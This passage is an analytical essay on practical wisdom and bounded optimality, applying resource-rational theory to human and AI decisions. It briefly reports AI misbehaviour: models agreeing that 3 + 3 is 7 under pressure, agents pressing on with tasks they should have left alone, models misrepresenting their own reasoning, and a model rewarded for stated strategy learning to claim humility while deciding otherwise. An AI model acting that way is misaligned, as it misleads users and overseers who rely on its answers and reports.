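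The theory also captures part of the integrative function, which is weighing conflicting values. If the physician can say how much loyalty and safety matter here, she can use expected utility to trade one against the other and the value of computation to decide how long to deliberate. But the theory doesn't supply the weights. Swartwood describes a student whose friend has handed in an essay bought online. Knowing exactly how to avoid angering the friend would not make the student wise, because a wise person also judges how much that goal matters compared with fairness and the friend's character. Kristjánsson and colleagues add that a person can sometimes blend two virtues, for example by being honest in a compassionate way. A formula can select this response only after someone has thought of it.

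The formal account does not specify the content of the blueprint function, a general picture of a good life. The theory starts from a utility function that somebody has already written, which is supposed to express that picture. At most, the theory can be used to work out when the picture is worth reconsidering. A complete utility function also resembles an explicit plan for life, and many philosophers reject the view that a wise person deduces each action from such a plan. According to Hacker-Wright, critics object that few good people have such a plan, that following it would sometimes require injustice, and that applying it would take judgment that the plan could not contain. Hacker-Wright accepts that nobody needs such a rigid plan but thinks that people can still direct their lives by an overall idea of what is worth doing.

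Emotional regulation is the part of practical wisdom that the formal account covers least. A feeling can be treated as a quick signal that saves thought, or as a source of error. This might explain why, as Kristjánsson and colleagues mention, people tend to choose more wisely for others than for themselves, probably because their feelings about themselves distort their judgment. But in the formal account feelings matter only for their effects, while Kristjánsson and colleagues think an emotion should also fit its object. If the physician's anger at her colleague were out of all proportion but happened to make her act promptly, nothing would be wrong with it on the formal account.

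McDowell, following Aristotle, distinguishes a virtuous person from a merely "continent" one, who does the right thing after overcoming a wish to do something else. When a brave person should stand firm, she doesn't see the danger as a reason to run, so she doesn't weigh it against her reasons for staying. Suppose two physicians report the drunk colleague at the same moment, but only one had to fight the urge to protect him. Aristotle would think better of the one who didn't. The two physicians score the same under bounded optimality, unless the struggle used up time or attention needed for something else.

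### Commitment under pressure

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) tries to connect efficient thinking with values more closely. On this account, people could hold an AI system responsible for what it does only if it is committed to the relevant norms, which takes more than obeying them. Since nobody can reliably read a system's beliefs and desires from its internal activity, Fleig-Goldstein looks for a sign of commitment in its behaviour.

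The proposal starts from resource-rationality. Any system counts as doing the best it can if the list of its limits is long enough, so an observer learns more by changing the limits. A rule for choosing chess moves may be excellent for a program that can look five moves ahead but poor for one that can look fifty ahead. If the first program gets enough memory to look fifty moves ahead but keeps its old rule, it is no longer making the best use of what it has. Fleig-Goldstein says a system has "meta-reflection" towards a goal if it continues to perform as well as its limits allow when those limits change, switching strategy where necessary. Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has meta-reflection towards that goal.

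Commitment then comes in degrees. One vegan eats meat when she is very hungry and nothing else is available, another only when she is starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. One person's commitment is stronger than another's if every condition that would make her break it would also make the other person break theirs, but not vice versa. This definition ranks the three vegans, but it can't rank someone who would break her commitment only out of hunger against someone who would do so only out of politeness.

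The same approach can distinguish between people who act alike for different reasons. Suppose two vegans both eat meat on the island. One thinks she is doing wrong, while the other thinks the norm has an exception for survival. Fleig-Goldstein predicts that a drug that strengthened their resolve might stop the first but would make no difference to the second, who was already doing what she thought right.

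The evidence about AI systems is thin. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 often agreed, whereas GPT-4 kept answering 6. Fleig-Goldstein counts this as a limited but genuine commitment to norms of reasoning. But GPT-4 may simply have acquired a fixed habit of rejecting false corrections to arithmetic, and meta-reflection is supposed to go beyond fixed habits. Many image generators failed in the opposite way. When asked for a room with no elephant, they drew an elephant, apologised when the user complained, and drew another.

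The proposal does add something to bounded optimality, because Fleig-Goldstein expects the agent to adapt by itself when its machine changes. Under bounded optimality, the best program for one machine may be a rigid routine that fails as soon as the machine changes, and the designer then has to find a new one. The ability to adapt is part of what people admire in a physician who goes on protecting her patients when she is tired, short of time and under pressure from the hospital to keep quiet.

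However, the proposal doesn't turn cleverness into wisdom, because a system can be committed to any end, as Fleig-Goldstein says explicitly. A swindler who invents a new fraud each time the banks tighten their checks shows strong commitment to fraud. A system that recycles only to win people's trust and manipulate them later still counts as committed to recycling. Fleig-Goldstein also defines two systems as aligned if they share the same commitments, which makes two dedicated swindlers aligned with each other. The proposal can exclude swindlers from the class of responsible agents by requiring commitment to moral norms, but someone else has to specify those norms.

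The proposal also doesn't help much with indeterminate ends, because the experimenter chooses the goal and measures success against an external standard, such as obeying traffic laws. This kind of test works for a definite goal like "eat no animal products", but not for "be a good friend". No one can judge whether the exhausted engineer is still being as good a friend as she can without knowing what a good friend would do for this man tonight.

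The two vegans on the island are the most promising case, because the test might reveal which version of a norm each of them holds, though not which version is right. Fleig-Goldstein suggests that showing them documentaries about veganism could strengthen the first woman's motivation, but a documentary might also persuade the second woman to give up her exception. If both then refused meat, the experimenter could not tell from their behaviour whether each woman had become more committed to her norm or had changed her mind about what was right.

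## Does the theory hold when a problem cannot be fully modelled?

The formal definitions still apply to a problem that cannot be fully modelled, but an agent can't get definite advice from them until someone fills the gaps in the model. Bounded optimality ranks programs by their average score over a set of environments, so it requires a list of environments and a probability for each. An agent deciding whether to do one more computation also needs to know how much its thinking time is worth. In the examples so far, someone had already supplied all this information.

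Whether the robot should keep simulating the shortcut can depend on these assumptions. Suppose each simulation subtracts 0.008 from its score, and 30 simulations have produced 15 successes and 15 failures. As in the earlier examples, the robot should stop if it began by treating every success rate as equally likely, but continue if it began by assuming that the shortcut works either one third or two thirds of the time. These results are only about 1.3 times as probable under the first assumption as under the second, so they hardly help the robot decide which is right. It could give each assumption a probability and average over them, but it would also need a basis for choosing those probabilities.

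### Problems with something missing

In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), the psychologists and computer scientists Johnson, Karimi and colleagues call a problem intractable if it doesn't lend itself to analytic techniques such as optimisation. They think wisdom exists to deal with such problems. The table lists the kinds of intractable problem they distinguish.

| Kind of problem | What is missing | Example |
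|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable values | A common scale for outcomes | Siblings weigh an inheritance against their relationship |
| Transformative choice | Stable preferences | Someone decides whether to have a child, which may change what she wants |
| Radical uncertainty | A full list of outcomes | A publisher in 1990 plans for the next thirty years |
| Chaos | Exact enough starting conditions | A farmer wants to know the weather on a day three months away |
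| Changing process | Past data that still apply | A shop forecasts sales after its customers' habits change |
| Situation far beyond experience | Similar cases | A doctor meets symptoms she has never seen |
| Computational explosion | Enough time or memory | A chess player wants the best possible opening move |

Some of these difficulties are not serious problems for the formal theory. Russell and Subramanian devised bounded optimality for problems that are too large to compute, such as chess. Chaos rules out an exact forecast, but the farmer can still use the average rainfall for the time of year. Values that are hard to compare are a more serious problem. Treating them as uncertainty about which ends to pursue helps only if someone can judge how the rival views compare.

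Radical uncertainty is harder still, because an agent cannot work out the expected utility of an outcome it hasn't thought of. The engineer valued exchanging her pension at 13.4 and keeping it at 12. Suppose she now reserves a 10% chance for "something I haven't imagined", which would leave her with an income of *x* thousand pounds a year if she had made the exchange but would not affect the pension if she had kept it. The exchange is then worth 0.9 × 13.4 + 0.1*x*, or 12.06 + 0.1*x*. She should still sign if the unimagined event would leave her with nothing, but not if it would put her £1,000 further into debt each year. She has no basis for choosing between these values of *x*, since she doesn't know what the event is.

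### Rules, and ways of managing them

According to Johnson and colleagues, people handle intractable problems with two kinds of strategy. One kind, object-level strategies, produces possible answers. Many of these are heuristics, rules of thumb that need only a few facts, such as "put family relationships first". Others involve telling a causal story about how events will unfold or using a formal procedure, such as a medical risk score.

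These strategies often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sensible proverbs, and somebody has to decide which one fits the occasion. People do this with metacognitive strategies, which they use to find the information a rule needs, to choose between rules, and to check that the result is plausible. Johnson and colleagues name six:

- recognising what one doesn't know (intellectual humility)
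- imagining several ways that events could unfold
- noticing how a situation resembles or differs from others
- seeking other people's perspectives
- balancing conflicting interests
- deferring to someone with more expertise

One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist. She realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms, so she consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. She considers whether the patient is unusual enough to make her colleague's expertise less useful, and then adopts the colleague's view.

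This list includes deferral, which the four functions of phronesis omit, but it gives less guidance than the formal theory. Daphne had to choose between trusting her own judgment and trusting a colleague. Saying that she needed to adapt to the context names the ability to choose correctly but does not explain how to do it. The list also does not specify how many colleagues she should consult before she treats the patient. Johnson and colleagues themselves leave open how best to formalise wise reasoning mathematically, and where its benefits would be too small to justify the computation.

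Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, offers a tentative definition that would be easier to test. On this view, wisdom consists of heuristics about heuristics, which a person uses to predict what would happen to an agent that followed a given rule. For example, someone considering the rule "accept any good offer that expires tonight" might foresee that salespeople would start giving her such deadlines. A researcher could compare such forecasts with what happened. But the definition doesn't exclude a swindler who forecasts the results of his rules extremely well.

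The six strategies don't exclude a swindler either, since he gains by seeing things from his victim's perspective. Johnson and colleagues note that most theories of wisdom also require concern for others, and that people who use these strategies tend to be more cooperative. One of their open questions is whether someone could use a wise AI system for malicious ends.

### The evidence about AI systems

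Johnson and colleagues argue that metacognition is AI's main weakness at present. They grant that language models have some of it, since models can monitor and control part of their own internal activity, sort maths problems by the method needed to solve them and, on easier problems, tell whether a step went in the right direction. But models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and they misjudge their goals, their abilities and the strength of their evidence. Their explanations of their reasoning can also misrepresent how they reached an answer.

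Most of this evidence concerns knowledge and confidence, so it supports the claim that models lack intellectual humility much better than the claim that they balance people's interests badly, which would need different tests. The evidence is also fairly old, because Johnson and colleagues submitted a revised version of the paper in December 2025 and the studies they cite predate the models of 2026.

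Later results show that some of the weaknesses persisted. Agents often went ahead with workplace tasks they should have left alone, and GPT-6 Astra misread the unfinished runs in its own experiment, an error that a plausibility check should have caught. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) still describes self-correction in models as fragile and often dependent on prompts or outside checks. However, two of the three researchers also worked on the wise-machines paper, and the studies they cite for this point date from 2022 to 2024. None of these results measures how well the newest models balance conflicting viewpoints.

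Newer models have weakened one of the arguments, though. Johnson and colleagues suggest that training alone may never be enough, because a language model predicts one token at a time and does not explicitly plan ahead. GPT-6 Astra works in much the same way, yet it can solve hard maths problems without writing any working. This shows that a model that predicts tokens can also do a good deal of unwritten problem-solving, but it isn't evidence of wisdom.

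To test for wisdom, Johnson and colleagues would start with tasks psychologists already use with people. The model reads a detailed social dilemma, or a choice between goods that seem impossible to compare, and reflects on what to do next. Human raters score its reasoning against criteria set in advance, and other models could take over the scoring if they agree with the raters. The dilemmas should be new, so the model can't have seen them in training, and some should concern the model's own conduct, such as whether to carry out a request whose ethics are debatable.

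The raters would need to guard against rewarding length, as the questionnaire on moral deliberation did. A model that considers six perspectives on every problem would probably impress the raters, even when the problem is as minor as choosing between two nearly identical printers. A good test would include dilemmas that deserve a quick answer and deduct marks for labouring over them.

Johnson and colleagues point out that developers usually reward a model's output, so the model may learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without learning how to reach them. They propose teaching it first to recognise when a strategy such as humility is called for, and then to carry the strategy out. Alternatively, a developer could ask for both a strategy and an answer, and reward the model only when both are right. They also suggest design changes, such as checkpoints where the model pauses if its confidence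 is too low. These proposals are reasonable but untested, and a model rewarded for its stated strategy could learn to write that it is being humble while choosing its answer in some other way.

### When less information gives a better answer

Some psychologists have a more fundamental objection to the formal theory. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that a heuristic can be more accurate than a method that uses more information, even if gathering and processing information took no effort. This goes further than the usual defence of heuristics, which is that they save effort at some loss of accuracy.

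One of their heuristics, take-the-best, is a way to guess which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities is larger. The person considers one clue at a time, starting with the one that has most often been right. When she finds a clue on which the cities differ, such as having a football team in the top league, she picks the city it favours and ignores the remaining clues.

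Gigerenzer and Brighton report 20 comparisons between take-the-best and multiple regression, a statistical method that weights every clue to fit past data as closely as possible. Regression fitted the known data better, but take-the-best predicted new cases better on average, although it looked up only 2.4 clues per decision and regression used 7.7. When other researchers tried neural networks and decision trees on the city problem, take-the-best did well but not noticeably better than those methods.

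A method that learns from few cases can fit accidents in the data as if they were patterns, which statisticians call overfitting. Suppose a crude rule always guesses 3 too low, so its squared error is 9. A flexible method is right on average, but its guesses vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 4, so its average squared error is 16. The crude rule is better here, but with ten times as much data, the flexible method's error would typically fall to about 1.6, well below the crude rule's 9.

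Google Flu Trends is a larger example. It estimated the share of visits to US doctors that were for flu, using 45 variables that its engineers had selected from 50 million search queries. It missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, so the engineers increased the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and Google shut the service down in 2015.

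*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google's forecasts of the share of doctor visits that were flu-related with a rule that predicts each week's share will equal the previous week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points and Google's was 0.38.

These errors use the final official figures, which health officials finalised only after the week had ended. With the figures first released, which are closer to what a forecaster would have had, the average error was 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google. A small regression that used only last week's figure did slightly better than the rule, at 0.24. So the study is strong evidence against one complicated model, but it doesn't show that a forecaster should avoid optimisation.

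Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, thinks the rule succeeded because it adapts quickly, not because it is simple. If flu visits jump from 2% to 5% and stay there, the rule is wrong by 3 points only once, because it repeats the last figure. A model tied to the old average is wrong by 3 points every week until someone updates it. But if visits double each week, from 1% to 2% to 4%, the rule predicts half the true figure each time. Castle adds that complex models can be adaptable too, and that a highly complex one won a recent forecasting competition.

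Gigerenzer and Brighton would agree that no rule works everywhere. They call their programme the study of ecological rationality, and its aim is to find out in which environments a given strategy succeeds or fails, and why.

### The resource-rational reply

Defenders of resource-rational analysis can accept all these results, because bounded optimality also predicts simple heuristics. An agent never knows its environment completely, so they score each strategy by its utility minus a penalty for the thinking it requires, averaged over every environment consistent with the agent's information. If flu visits are as likely to rise as to fall by any given amount, and nothing else helps to predict the change, last week's figure is the best available forecast. In many environments, an agent with few past cases will also do best with a rule that has few parameters to estimate.

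The reply also explains how less information can be better. Free information cannot make a decision worse on average if the agent gives it the right weight. Ordinary regression doesn't give it the right weight, because it treats estimates from a small sample as if they were exact.

But Katsikopoulos and colleagues based the flu rule on psychological research into how people rely on recent events when things change quickly, not on this formula. Once a theorist knows that the rule worked, she can easily describe a set of environments in which it is optimal. If she can do the same for any successful strategy, calling a strategy optimal explains very little.

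In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis criticised theories in which the mind combines evidence almost perfectly. They argued that researchers can adjust the assumed prior beliefs and utilities in so many arbitrary ways that no data could refute the models.

For example, suppose the house seller who should hold out for £290,000 instead accepts a first offer of £260,000. By the same formula, she was right to accept if a week's wait costs her at least £8,000 rather than £500, since (1 − 0.6)²/2 = 0.08, and 0.08 of the £100,000 range of possible offers is £8,000. A researcher who infers the cost of waiting from her choice can therefore make almost any sale look optimal. The click costs in the cartoon spider experiment posed a milder version of this risk.

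### What would count as a test

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, accepts that nobody can refute the assumption of resource-rationality, since a long enough list of limits makes any behaviour optimal. But a researcher can be wrong about which limits a person has.

The argument is that researchers should begin with few limits and add more only when the data require it. One clear error refutes the hypothesis that people reason perfectly about probability, but no run of correct answers can refute the hypothesis that memory limits them, because they might still fail on a harder problem. A researcher who begins by assuming perfect reasoning will therefore settle on the truth eventually in either case, while one who insists on a memory limit will never discover the mistake if there is no limit. Fleig-Goldstein extends this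 to longer lists of hypotheses, as long as each adds a limit to the one before.

This is a good defence of a research method, but the guarantee has no deadline for reaching the truth and doesn't provide a standard of wisdom. One of Fleig-Goldstein's examples of a limit is taking too few mental samples given the resources available, which is a failure to use limited thought well. If that counts as a limit, then the engineer who spent three hours on printers did as well as she could, given her tendency to waste evenings that way.

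A stricter test would fix the assumptions before anyone sees the choice. The researcher could add up what a week's delay costs the house seller in mortgage payments and bills, and use local sales to estimate the offers she should expect. He would then predict the lowest offer she will accept, and predict a lower figure for a similar seller who loses more by waiting. If sellers accept much less than predicted, or ignore the cost of delay, the prediction has failed. He can then propose another limit, such as a dread of haggling, but he has to measure it separately and test it on new sellers. He should also check whether a simpler theory, such as "people take the third offer", predicts their choices better.

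Reasoning models suit this kind of test because researchers can set the token budget and the value of each question. When Fan and colleagues did so, most models answered the questions in order and largely ignored their point values, so their behaviour was not optimal for those exams. A defender of the theory could reply that this behaviour was optimal for the models' training, if they had been trained on one problem at a time. To test that reply, a developer could first predict that only a model trained on exams with a shared budget will favour the valuable questions, then train one copy of a model on such exams and another on single problems.

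### A request that nobody planned for

Suppose the engineer's AI assistant also looks after a folder of family papers. While she is on a long flight, a cousin with access to the folder asks the assistant to permanently delete the letters of an aunt who has just died. The cousin says that the aunt wanted this, that the letters reveal a secret about a living neighbour, and that another relative will copy them from the folder and post them online in the morning. The assistant has never had a request like this, and neither deleting the letters nor publishing the secret could be undone.

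Let deleting the letters be worth 4 if it is right and −20 if it is wrong, and let *p* be the probability that it is right. If the assistant waits, the engineer can settle the question when she lands, but there is an expected loss *d* from publication in the meantime. The options are worth

deleting: 4*p* − 20(1 − *p*)

waiting: 4*p* − *d*

so the assistant should delete the letters only if *d* is greater than 20(1 − *p*). If *d* is 3, it should delete them when *p* is 0.95 and wait when *p* is 0.6. The formula gives a definite answer for each pair of numbers, but the assistant has no record of similar cases from which to estimate them. More thinking is unlikely to reveal what the aunt wanted, so there is little point in reasoning about that all night.

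The assistant could avoid the numbers by following a simple rule of never doing anything irreversible until the owner agrees. It would then wait, just as someone using take-the-best stops at the first decisive clue. The rule is easy to follow and probably right for most irreversible requests, but in this case it ignores the threat of publication.

Johnson and colleagues suggest, among other strategies for AI, a bias toward inaction, where a system doesn't take an action that risks harm according to any one of several conflicting norms. This strategy also rules out deleting the letters. But doing nothing risks harm to the neighbour, so the assistant needs the metacognitive strategies as well. If it considers her perspective, it may see that she needs the letters to stay private but doesn't need them destroyed. It could then lock the folder until the engineer lands.

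Suppose that locking the folder prevents publication but causes inconvenience worth 0.2, so this option is worth 4*p* − 0.2. Locking is better than waiting if *d* is above 0.2, and better than deleting unless *p* is above 0.99. The assistant can therefore be very unsure about both numbers and still know what to do. This is a strength of the formal account when a model is incomplete, because it can show that some gaps don't matter. It also gives the assistant a reason to stop there instead of consulting a dozen relatives, who might spread the secret. But the idea of locking the folder did not come from the formula, and locking it achieves nothing if the other relative already has copies.

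Bounded optimality also applies to the designer's choice of a general policy. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 unfamiliar, irreversible requests are mistaken, each mistake loses 20, and each pause to ask loses 0.2. Always acting at once loses 1,000 and always asking loses 200, so asking is better as long as more than 1% of requests are mistaken. The assistant's unprecedented request may therefore belong to a class that the designer knows well, but she still has to decide which class that is. If she counts it as clearing out old files, where mistakes may be rarer than 1%, then by the same calculation the assistant should delete the letters without asking.
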